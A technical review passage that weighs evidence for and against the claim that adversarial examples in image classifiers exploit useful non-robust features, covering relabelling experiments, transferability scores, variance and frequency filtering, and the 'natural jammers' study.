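Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their rebuilt datasets that small perturbations carry patterns that predict the class of new pictures, and that a network becomes less fragile when those patterns stop predicting the label. The first conclusion could be wrong if the signal in the perturbations consists of leaked robust features, or of quirks that a new network copies from the old one. The second could be wrong if the robustified pictures still contain fragile patterns that predict the label. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the experiments, with replies from the team, and several groups have run further tests since.

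### Robust features in the relabelled pictures

The attack that builds $D_{rand}$ can shift a picture's robust features slightly toward its new random label. To measure how much a classifier could learn from this leak, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the relabelled pictures with only ten robust features as input. These features came from another linear model, trained on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks, and each is a weighted sum of the pixels that scores one class. The worst perturbation of a linear feature follows from a formula, so Goh could prove that the features are robust at an $\ell_2$ size of 0.25 without running an attack.

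On ordinary test pictures, this classifier reached 23.5% accuracy after training on $D_{rand}$ and 6.81% after training on $D_{det}$, where guessing gives 10%. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the 2019 score on the nine-class ImageNet subset. The corresponding CIFAR-10 score is 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share of the original result than Goh's comparison implies. The measured leak is also a lower bound, since a deep robust network might extract more than ten weighted sums can.

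The score on $D_{det}$ is below chance, so leaked robust features can't explain why networks trained on it do well. Engstrom and colleagues replied that concern about this leakage was one of their main reasons for building $D_{det}$.

A separate comment concerns the definition. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what non-robust features look like when they are linear. Let $f$ be a weighted sum of the pixels with weights $a$, scaled to have variance 1. Its usefulness under the worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ is then

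$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\sigma_a},$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the unscaled sum across pictures. For an $\ell_2$ attack, $\|a\|_*$ is the length of $a$, and for an $\ell_\infty$ attack it is the sum of the absolute weights. Usefulness can't exceed 1. A linear feature along a single direction is therefore non-robust to an $\ell_2$ attack whenever the pictures' standard deviation along that direction is below $\varepsilon$.

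Goh plotted the principal directions of CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much variation they account for. The fragile directions were poor predictors, so none was both useful and fragile. Goh could still build a useful non-robust feature by pooling many fragile directions that each predict the class weakly, like the faint pattern over 1,600 values in the invented pictures. Mixing one robust, useful direction with one fragile, useless direction also produces such a feature, which is the gap in the definition that Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

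The results on $D_{det}$ can't come from such mixtures, because an attack reverses only the useless part and leaves the robust part associated with the wrong class. Goh notes that no concise definition yet separates the two kinds.

### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

PGD follows the gradient toward the target class, and that gradient may point partly along patterns typical of the class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, asked whether an attack could succeed without them. Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten others from different random starting weights. The attack then looks for a small perturbation that lowers

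$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

The first term is low when the attacked network $f$ predicts the target class $t$, and the second is low when the other ten networks $f_i$ predict the true class $y$. Nakkiran then relabelled the perturbed training images using the fixed rule from $D_{det}$ and trained a new network on them.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | New training on the relabelled pictures: agreement with true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
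|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $\ell_2$ 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool their target almost every time but hardly ever fool another network, even one outside the ten. A network trained on the perturbed images learns only to match the visible content to its shifted label. Nakkiran concludes that ordinary PGD finds features and that "bugs" are also abundant.

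Besides keeping target-class patterns out, the second term of the attack rewards strengthening the fragile patterns of the original class. Under the fixed rule, the new network would learn to associate those patterns with the wrong label, which could lower its accuracy even if the perturbation also carried some target-class patterns. Crawford and colleagues ran a version with random labels, in which the original class does not predict the label. Accuracy was 11.3%, about chance, so the perturbations contain no target-class signal that a new network can use.

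Nakkiran's rerun with ordinary PGD also shows that the size of the 2019 effect depends on the experimental setup. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, the new network predicted the shifted labels more often than the true ones, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. Nakkiran used ten attack steps instead of 100, much larger perturbations and a smaller network. Accuracy on the true labels was still well above chance in every run with ordinary PGD.

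Nakkiran also built a dataset in which the only pattern is a robust one. Every picture is either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $+1$, a rule based on overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changes of 0.01 to each pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to give opposite answers to nearly identical pictures, so its output must change steeply between them. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

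A further objection is that every dataset has non-robust features under the 2019 definition. In the earlier example of invented pictures with three values, the second and third values are zero in every real picture. The first value is a robust feature. Adding 1,000 times the second value to it gives a feature that is identical on every real picture, but an attacker can reverse this new feature with a tiny change to the second value. The two features differ only off the image manifold. The definition doesn't address whether training leads networks to rely on a fragile version.

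Engstrom and colleagues accepted most of this, since they had never claimed that useful features were the only cause. They had argued that fixing the "bugs" would not be enough. They added that networks trained on the black and white pictures are vulnerable only with wrong labels or overfitting.

They also used Nakkiran's dataset to answer Wallace, who interpreted the relabelling experiments as copying one network into another. Wallace trained a small network on 32 points in a square with random labels, so there was no general pattern to learn. A second network, trained only on adversarial versions of these points with the wrong labels, still classified 23 of the original 32 correctly. This could mean that a network can be copied using any set of pictures labelled the way it labels them. But the attacked network assigns nearly all of Nakkiran's pictures their given labels, and a network trained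 on them learns nothing useful. For the relabelling experiments to work, the perturbations must also contain something that other networks can learn.

### A score for whether a perturbation changes data features

Crawford and colleagues treat Nakkiran's perturbations and ordinary ones as two ends of a range, and they built a score that places any given perturbation on it. They assume that networks trained from different random starting weights end up with similar decision rules because they learn the same patterns in the data. A perturbation that changes those patterns should then change the answers of all of them. The score takes three steps:

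1. Train four more networks with the same architecture and procedure as the attacked network, and average their predicted probabilities.
2. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the averaged probabilities for the original picture and for the perturbed one. This distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they favour different classes.
3. Divide by the average distance between unmodified pictures of the original class and unmodified pictures of the target class.

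Suppose the four networks' averaged probabilities for unmodified cat and deer images are typically 0.8 apart. If a perturbation aimed at "deer" moves the averaged probabilities for a cat image by 0.04, its score is $0.04/0.8 = 0.05$, and the networks still classify the image as a cat. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the averaged probabilities about as much as replacing the cat with a real deer would. Crawford and colleagues call perturbations with scores near 0 "adversarial bugs".

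They checked the score's premise in two ways. First, if non-transferable perturbations don't use data features, networks trained on them should not generalise. Both relabelled versions gave accuracies near or below chance (11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule). Second, features of the data should survive augmentations, the random changes made to pictures during training, which here were horizontal flips, small crops, rotations of up to 2 degrees and slight colour changes. The team perturbed test pictures by up to 16/255 and then augmented them. Ordinary adversarial pictures kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Non-transferable ones kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original picture's label. These perturbations depend on exact pixel positions and values, so a slight shift of the picture usually undoes them.

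The mixture of bugs and data features that attacks exploit depends strongly on the size of the attack. Among successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% scored below 0.10 at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. As attacks grow, they shift from mostly exploiting bugs to mostly changing data features. For an adversarially trained network, the share at 8/255 was 36.6% and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. Some of the failures that remain after adversarial training therefore do not come from non-robust features.

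The two weaknesses also respond to different treatments. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method designed to find weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At 1/255, it cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to change data features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

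Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around pictures along two random directions in pixel space. The loss for the target label has a sharp minimum around bugs, but around perturbations that change data features it curves about as much as around real pictures. This suggests that a bug sits in a narrow pocket of the attacked network's class region, though a few plots along two directions are weak evidence about the region's overall shape.

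The score counts anything shared by networks with the same architecture and training as a feature of the data, so a quirk of the architecture common to all five networks would be wrongly counted as one. The experiments on relabelled pictures are less prone to this error because they test accuracy on real images.

### Fragile patterns under other ways of learning

All these tests use networks that learn from labelled pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a useful feature should help however a network learns. Besides supervised learning, they used three methods that learn from pictures without labels:

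- **Contrastive learning** trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, and different outputs for different pictures.
- **Masked image modelling** hides patches of a picture and trains a network to fill them in.
- **Diffusion models** learn to remove noise added to a picture.

They trained networks with each method on robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting activations, this time with labels, and tested it on real pictures. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original pictures. The lowest of the four methods' ratios was 0.791 for the robustified pictures and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134.

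Non-robust features also transfer poorly from contrastive to supervised learning. When Li and colleagues extracted non-robust pictures from a contrastively trained network, contrastive learning on them reached 60.02% accuracy, but supervised learning reached only 18.71%. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method.

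Part of the transfer failure comes from the form of the attack. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered a classifier's accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%, while a direct attack on the classifier lowered it to 0.78%. An attack that pushed the network's output for an image as far as possible from its original value lowered accuracy to 33.20%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between methods isn't absolute.

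The low scores on the non-robust pictures also have a less damaging explanation. Each picture in that dataset lies within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 from a randomly chosen photograph, so its visible content has nothing to do with its label. A method that learns without labels gains little by encoding a faint pattern when the photograph dominates its objective, and the linear classifier added afterwards can't use a pattern that the activations leave out. The pattern still predicts the class just as well, and the 2019 definition of "useful" requires only that. Li and colleagues show that fragile patterns are useful mainly to networks that learn from labels, so they are less broadly useful than a feature such as a dog's shape.

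### Robust and fragile patterns that come together

The robustified dataset works as intended only if gradient descent can reproduce a robust network's activations without also adding fragile patterns that predict the class. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested this by training networks on relabelled pictures, so that the networks learned mainly fragile patterns, and then testing them on robustified test pictures. If the robustified pictures contained no fragile patterns that predict the class, a network trained with random labels should do no better than chance, and one trained with labels assigned by a fixed rule should do worse than chance.

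Springer and colleagues made the robustified CIFAR-10 test pictures from networks trained to resist $\ell_2$ perturbations of sizes from 1/16 to 1. Networks trained with random labels scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on them. Goh obtained 23.5% from leaked robust features alone, so these scores are weak evidence that fragile patterns survived. Networks trained under the fixed rule scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. This is only slightly above chance, but robust features should have pulled the score well below chance, so some fragile patterns must have survived. On the nine-class ImageNet subset, where Springer and colleagues put chance at 11.1%, the fixed-rule networks scored between 21.8% and 24.4%.

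They explain this by entanglement, meaning that some fragile patterns are small parts of larger robust ones. For example, the texture of a dog's nose is part of the whole dog, so a search that reproduces the dog also reproduces the nose. Such a pattern looks like noise in a perturbation because the perturbation contains only that part. Other fragile patterns may be accidents of the dataset unrelated to visible content, and the experiment doesn't rule them out.

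Springer and colleagues also found that features are more widely shared when networks are slightly robust. A standard network correctly classified 79.9% of test pictures that came from a network trained at 1/16, but only 58.3% of those that came from another standard network. Targeted attacks computed on slightly robust networks also transferred much better. This may still fit the 2019 explanation of transfer by non-robust features, because the attacks allowed perturbations of length 2, and a feature that withstands 1/16 may well be non-robust at 2.

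### Fragile features after removal

Crawford and colleagues found that standard training on robustified images can relearn non-robust features that remain in them. The table compares networks trained in the standard way on robustified CIFAR-10 with the adversarially trained networks that supplied the activations. The third column gives the maximum $\ell_2$ length of a perturbation under the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

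| Study | Attack | Largest $\ell_2$ length | Standard training on robustified data | Adversarially trained source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | $\ell_2$ 0.25, PGD | 0.25 | 48.20% | 82.48% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | $\ell_2$ 0.5, PGD | 0.5 | 21.85% | 70.90% |
| Li and colleagues | $\ell_2$ 0.5, AutoAttack | 0.5 | 19.49% | – |
| Crawford and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$ 3/255, PGD | 0.65 | 42.2% | 83.2% |
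| Li and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255, AutoAttack | 0.87 | 12.37% | – |
| Crawford and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$ 5/255, PGD | 1.09 | 9.3% | 78.8% |
| Crawford and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, PGD | 1.74 | 2.0% | 61.6% |

The fall from 61.6% to 2.0% does not by itself refute the 2019 result, because the attacks differ in size. A perturbation of 8/255 can be about three and a half times as long as the largest one Ilyas and colleagues used in this test, which was 0.5. At that size, Li and colleagues used the stronger AutoAttack and found nearly the same accuracy as the original 21.85%. The newer figures show that accuracy continues to fall as the attack grows, to almost zero.

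The rows can't be compared by perturbation size alone. Crawford and colleagues' network did better at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 3/255 than the 2019 network did at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, although the $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can have a larger $\ell_2$ norm. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can't concentrate the change in a few pixels, the source network had trained against larger perturbations, and the attack had to produce one particular wrong class. Augmentation also affects the results, and Li and colleagues' 19.49% falls to 8.24% without the usual random flips and crops.

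One explanation of the gap is that robustified data protect against attacks on features but not against bugs. Crawford and colleagues tested this with their score. Of the successful attacks at 8/255 on the network trained on robustified data, only 9.6% scored below 0.10, so most changed patterns that the ensemble also uses. They then built a second robustified dataset from the activations of this network. As in the non-robust dataset, the images looked like the random images they started from, not like their targets.

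Crawford and colleagues conclude that robustified datasets still contain non-robust features, and that a dataset can't determine how a network computes its answer. When a dog's shape predicts the label, standard training doesn't prevent a network from detecting that shape by its most fragile parts. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggests another reason features might be fragile, which is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

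The benefit is even smaller for other learning methods. Li and colleagues trained networks with all four methods on images robustified with an $\ell_\infty$-robust network. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, accuracy was 3.52% for supervised learning and 0.23% for the worst method.

### Why mislabelled adversarial pictures teach anything

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed a network with one hidden layer and two classes. The argument starts from an earlier theorem about training pictures $x_n$ with labels $y_n = \pm 1$ that are nearly perpendicular to each other. After long training, the network's answer for a new picture $z$ has the same sign as

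$$\sum_n \lambda_n y_n \langle x_n, z\rangle,$$

where the $\lambda_n$ are positive weights and $\langle x_n, z\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching pixels. The network in effect compares $z$ with every training picture and adds up their labels, giving more weight to similar pictures.

The quickest way to change this sum is to move $z$ along $s = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$, a weighted combination of the whole training set. The attack toward a new label $t_n$ therefore adds $t_n s$, scaled to length $\varepsilon$, to each picture. A second network trained on the perturbed pictures adds them up in the same way, each multiplied by its label $t_n$. Each perturbation already contains a factor of $t_n$, and $t_n \cdot t_n = 1$, so every perturbation contributes the same image $s$. The original pictures contribute with random signs and largely cancel. For a typical test picture, the perturbations'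 contribution relative to that of the original pictures grows roughly with the square root of the number of training pictures. The second network then gives the same answers as the first on most test pictures.

CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the assumptions, because at most 3,072 pictures can be mutually perpendicular in its pixel space and it has 50,000 training pictures. The later theorem of Kumano and colleagues for wide networks drops this condition and holds for any data distribution, but it requires a width that grows with the square of the input dimension, so that the weights barely move during training. It guarantees agreement only for pictures far enough from the decision boundary.

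The theorems prove that the second network agrees with the first, not that it is correct, so it generalises only if the first one did. This fits feature distillation, the process that Wallace and the original authors both describe. The theorems also don't show that the transferred features are fragile. The image $s$ is built from whole training pictures, so it contains their broad, visible differences as well as their faint ones, and it is invisible in the perturbed picture only because the attack scales it down. This is the leak that Goh measured. In the first of the two works, Kumano and colleagues state that they don't consider whether the perturbations are robust or non-robust. To handle labels flipped by a fixed rule, they add the assumption that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features, which is what $D_{det}$ is supposed to establish.

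### What remains of the 2019 claim

None of these tests refutes the claim that CIFAR-10 contains fragile patterns that predict the class, but the evidence for it comes mainly from $D_{det}$, because the leak Goh found weakens the evidence from $D_{rand}$. Nakkiran's perturbations rule out the stronger claim that every adversarial example exploits such a pattern, which Ilyas and colleagues never made. Crawford and colleagues' scores support a claim that depends on perturbation size, since features account for most successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network at 5/255 and above, but not at 1/255. Li and colleagues' tests limit the demonstrated usefulness of these patterns largely to networks that learn from labels. The theory supports the claim that perturbations carry what a network has learned about the classes, but does not establish how much of that is fragile.

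A network trained on a robustified dataset relies less on non-robust features than a standard network, but it still uses some. Changing only the training pictures raises robust accuracy against small perturbations, and the gain holds under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5. However, Springer and colleagues found fragile patterns in robustified pictures, and Crawford and colleagues found that networks learn such patterns from them again. Any difference in geometry between a network trained on robustified data and a standard one therefore reflects only partial removal.

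## Filtering images by variance and by spatial frequency

The robustified dataset keeps whatever one adversarially trained network encodes, including that network's flaws. A more direct approach is to choose part of the image signal in advance, remove it with a mathematical filter, and test what a network can still learn. This doesn't depend on a second network, but no simple filter separates robust features from non-robust ones, so every filter removes some of both.

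### Classifying from 2% of the variance

Principal components, which Goh plotted for trucks and frogs, are perpendicular directions in pixel space, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 of them, and the variances along them are the eigenvalues in the participation ratio. Every picture equals the average picture plus some amount of each component, so setting a component's amount to zero and converting back to pixels removes that component.

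Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, did this to both the training and the test pictures of CIFAR-10, then trained two networks on each version. One was a standard convolutional network, and the other was 1-Lipschitz, which means that changing the picture moves its vector of class scores by no more than the length of the change. The gap between two scores can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times that length, so if the correct class leads by more than $\sqrt{2} \times 0.14 \approx 0.20$, no perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.14 (36/255) can change the answer.

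Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images with such a lead. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas PGD gives an upper bound. The perturbation is smaller than the 0.25 and 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
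| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

Removing the first 512 components eliminates 98% of the images' variance, yet a standard network still classifies 85% of the test set correctly, while the 1-Lipschitz network does no better than guessing. A standard network reaches 39% accuracy using only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance.

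Goh's formula for linear features gives a rough idea of why a robust classifier can't use these directions. CIFAR-10's colour values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the brightness range, so the total variance over 3,072 values is about 190. The faint directions hold 2% of that, a little under 4, spread over 2,560 directions, so the standard deviation is about 0.04 per direction. A perturbation of 0.14 moves a picture three and a half standard deviations along any one of them. Combining many directions in a weighted sum doesn't help, because the sum is itself a single direction in the same subspace.

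This argument doesn't cover non-linear features. The faint part of a typical picture has a total length of about 2, fourteen times the size of the perturbation, so an attacker can't erase all of it. The 9% therefore describes what these 1-Lipschitz networks learned, and doesn't prove that no robust classifier exists for the faint 2%. The case against a robust classifier is stronger for the last 1,024 components, because their total length is only about 0.2.

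The strongest components are also a poor basis for classification. With components 1 to 16 alone, a standard network fits at least 99% of its training pictures but classifies only 43% of the test set correctly. Most of the robust signal lies in components 17 to 512, which hold about a quarter of the variance. Adding them to the first 16 raises certified accuracy from 31% to 61%. Adding the faint components instead raises certified accuracy only to 35%, although it doubles the standard network's accuracy from 43% to 86%.

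### Why robust classification can need more data

Prach and Lampert built that last combination, strong and faint components without the middle ones, to resemble a problem they had proved a theorem about. Its inputs have $d$ coordinates. The first $d-1$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and an arbitrary rule $\phi$ assigns a label to each combination of them. The last coordinate has a tiny magnitude $\delta$ and the same sign as the label.

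A standard classifier can always get the label right by reading the last coordinate. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero with a perturbation of size $\delta$, so a robust classifier has to learn $\phi$. A perfect robust classifier exists, because a small perturbation can't turn a $+1$ into a $-1$. But $\phi$ is an arbitrary table, so a classifier can learn only the entries that appear in the training data.

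The theorem sets $d = \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 7$ for $n$ training examples. With 50,000 examples, as in CIFAR-10, $d$ is 23 and the table has $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, entries. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On all other inputs any learner can only guess, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, stays below 51%.

CIFAR-10 resembles this problem only loosely, since its strong components generalise to some extent. The effect of more data gives the resemblance some support. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 points.

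### What the faint directions mean for dimension

These measurements concern the image manifold, but "2,560 faint directions" is a count of straight axes, not an estimate of the manifold's own dimension. In the theorem's example, the last coordinate is an exact function of the others, so deleting it removes the feature that makes the problem easy without changing the number of independent coordinates.

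Something similar may be true of photographs. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of about 28, based on how quickly the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as the training set grows. If that is roughly right, the images form a low-dimensional surface that bends slightly into thousands of directions, and these small bends carry information about the class.

These bends hardly affect the participation ratio. Deleting components 513 to 3,072 reduces the sum of the eigenvalues by 2% and its square by about 4%, but barely changes the sum of their squares. A participation ratio of 10, which Salvatore and colleagues found for real pictures of one class, would drop only to about 9.6, even though the 2,560 deleted directions are enough to support 85% accuracy on their own.

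### Information in the data and information a network uses

Networks trained on filtered images can reach high accuracy using a signal that networks trained on ordinary images make little use of. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, tested separately whether a signal is enough for high accuracy and whether ordinary networks use it. When they trained networks on images that kept only one band of principal components or spatial frequencies, almost every band was useful. On ImageNet, a middle-to-high frequency band in which a person can't recognise anything gave over 65% accuracy. Randomly chosen subspaces also predicted the label well.

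Ramesh and colleagues then trained networks on the original images and filtered only the test images. Removing the lowest frequencies from the test images reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. They conclude that the faint part of the data largely repeats what the strong part contains, and that ordinary training mostly learns the strong part.

The second experiment can't settle whether standard networks depend on faint patterns, although this result seems to count against the idea. A picture without its low frequencies looks very different from the training data, so a network could fail on it even if it normally relied heavily on the remaining frequencies. Accuracy on clean pictures is also a poor guide to vulnerability, because a network may get most of its evidence from the strong components and still be sensitive enough to a faint one that an attacker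 can change its answer.

On Tiny-ImageNet, which components seem most useful for recognition depends on how they are divided. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained a small network on images that kept only the top components, up to 90% of the variance, and got 45% test accuracy. Training on the bottom components, with 20% of the variance, gave 55%. They conclude that the most useful features for recognition are in the low-variance part. Ramesh and colleagues accept these numbers but point out that collecting a fixed share of variance from the bottom takes a huge number of components, "essentially all of them". Their own experiments show that the top components are the most informative. Both findings can hold if each low-variance component carries little label information but there are very many of them, as the CIFAR-10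 results also suggest.

### From variance to spatial frequency

A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes across the image. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and colour, while high frequencies make up edges and fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps only the waves below a cut-off frequency, which blurs the image, and a high-pass filter keeps only those above it.

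Filtering by frequency overlaps with filtering by variance. In photographs, a wave's amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so high frequencies carry little variance. Ramesh and colleagues also note that if the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance between them, the principal components are waves.

Networks can classify images from low or high spatial frequencies alone. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely filtered images. Accuracy stayed above 30% when low-pass filtering left little more than blobs of colour, and reached 50% when only nearly invisible high-frequency patterns remained.

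Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, seem to contradict this. On CIFAR-10, with a cut-off radius of 12, networks trained on low-pass images scored 75.2% and networks trained on high-pass images scored 10.0%, which is chance. But they tested on ordinary images, which contain strong low-frequency content that was absent from the high-pass training images. The low score reflects that mismatch at least as much as any lack of information in the high frequencies.

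The frequencies that matter most in an adversarial perturbation depend on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's output. For standard CIFAR-10 networks these were high frequencies, and adversarial training moved them lower. For ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet networks they were already low to middle before any adversarial training. Many researchers once thought of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise, partly because of this peculiarity of CIFAR-10.

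Removing low frequencies also reduces accuracy more on some datasets than on others. When Maiya and colleagues randomly deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny-ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

More recent work finds that the architecture also matters. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that attacks on a standard ImageNet transformer contain less high-frequency content than attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network, but more middle-frequency content than attacks on an adversarially trained transformer. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks fooled convolutional networks through middle and high frequencies, and transformers through low and middle ones. "Non-robust" and "high-frequency"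 are therefore different properties, though they often coincide on small images.

### Images that only one of two networks gets right

Most of the experiments so far test which parts of the signal help a standard network. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fragile patterns can also hurt one on ordinary images that nobody has attacked. The study ran two ResNet-50 networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, one with standard training and one with adversarial training against $\ell_2$ perturbations up to size 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, changes each pixel value by less than one brightness step.

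| Which network is right | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.14% |
| Only the standard network | 5,002 | 10.00% |
| Only the robust network | 2,140 | 4.28% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.57% |

They attribute the standard network's success on the standard-only images to fragile shortcuts, and its errors on the robust-only images to fragile patterns that point to the wrong class. They call these patterns natural jammers.

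To test this, they removed high frequencies with a low-pass filter, keeping only those within a radius $r$ of the centre of the spectrum, and measured the standard network's accuracy again. At $r=30$, its accuracy on the standard-only images fell from 100% to 23.7%. At $r=50$, a milder filter, its accuracy on the robust-only images rose from 0% to 31.8%. These results come from different cut-offs, so they don't show how a single filter affects both sets of images.

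The sorting also sets the network's starting accuracy at 100% on the images it got right and 0% on the images it got wrong, so any change to its answers can only lower the first figure or raise the second. Cropping and enlarging the images had the same two effects as blurring them. A useful control would be to sort the images with two standard networks trained from different random weights, which would also disagree on some images, and apply the same filter. Zhang and colleagues compare standard networks only with robust ones, so it is unclear how much of the recovery is due to robustness.

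Still, filtering moved a third of the robust-only images to the correct class out of 1,000, which random changes of answer would almost never do. The low frequencies of those images must already have supported the correct class, but something in the high frequencies outweighed them. The other two thirds were still misclassified after filtering.

The low-pass filter causes more errors than it corrects. At $r=50$, it corrected about 680 robust-only images, but accuracy on the images that both networks had classified correctly fell to 85.1%, adding about 4,900 errors. The filter removes robust signal along with non-robust signal, and it gives the network blurred images unlike those it was trained on. Either could cause the new errors.

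### The grafting and cropping tests

If jammers were harmful patterns in their own right, they should mislead the standard network in other images too. To test this, Zhang and colleagues combined the high frequencies of a robust-only image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks classify correctly, to see whether the standard network would give the robust-only image's wrong answer. It did so for 0.17% of random pairs. As a control, they split robust-only images into low and high frequencies and recombined them, and the network gave the same wrong answer as before for 99.9% of them.

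They conclude that a jammer works only when its fine detail lines up with the spatial structure of its own picture, which they call spectral-spatial locking. The grafting test rules out a pattern that produces the same wrong label in any picture, but it is weaker evidence for locking. The standard network already classified the receiving images correctly, and their low frequencies alone are enough for the right answer about 85% of the time. A weak cue that changes the prediction for an ambiguous picture would fail in such a clear one, whether or not it was aligned. Grafting onto images whose low frequencies are as ambiguous as those of the jammer's original picture would separate the two explanations.

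Zhang and colleagues used cropping to test whether being jammed is a lasting property of an image. They cut 2% off the edges of every image, resized it to the original size and sorted all 50,000 again. Of the 2,140 robust-only images, 738 (about a third) left the group and 873 others joined it, so the group grew by only 6%. With an 8% crop, the group overlapped even less with the original but still had about 2,290 images.

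Zhang and colleagues describe this as a redistribution of vulnerability, in which new jammers replace the ones that the crop disables. The numbers also fit a simpler description, in which a slight crop moves images near a decision boundary across it in both directions. Neither network's overall accuracy changes much, so the number of images on which the two disagree stays about the same.

Which images count as jammed also depends on the pair of networks being compared. Across 17 robust networks, each paired with a standard network of the same architecture, the robust-only share ranged from 3.14% to 5.28% and the standard-only share from 7.61% to 21.00%. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two groups as the number of images in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.40 to 0.47 for networks of the same architecture trained with different perturbation limits, and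 usually below 0.15 between architectures. One therefore can't compile a list of jammed ImageNet images that would hold for every classifier.

Zhang and colleagues call jamming a property of the "model-data geometry" and assume that images have separate robust and non-robust latent manifolds. But they measured only accuracies and overlaps between groups of images, not the shape or dimension of the image manifold, a class region or a representation.

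### Whether a low-frequency network is a robust one

Chen and colleagues passed adversarial CIFAR-10 images through low-pass filters of increasing width before classifying them. For standard convolutional networks, accuracy rose with the width as the images became recognisable, and peaked at around 40%. It then fell to zero as wider filters let the rest of the perturbation through. They infer that filtering out middle and high frequencies can reduce a network's vulnerability.

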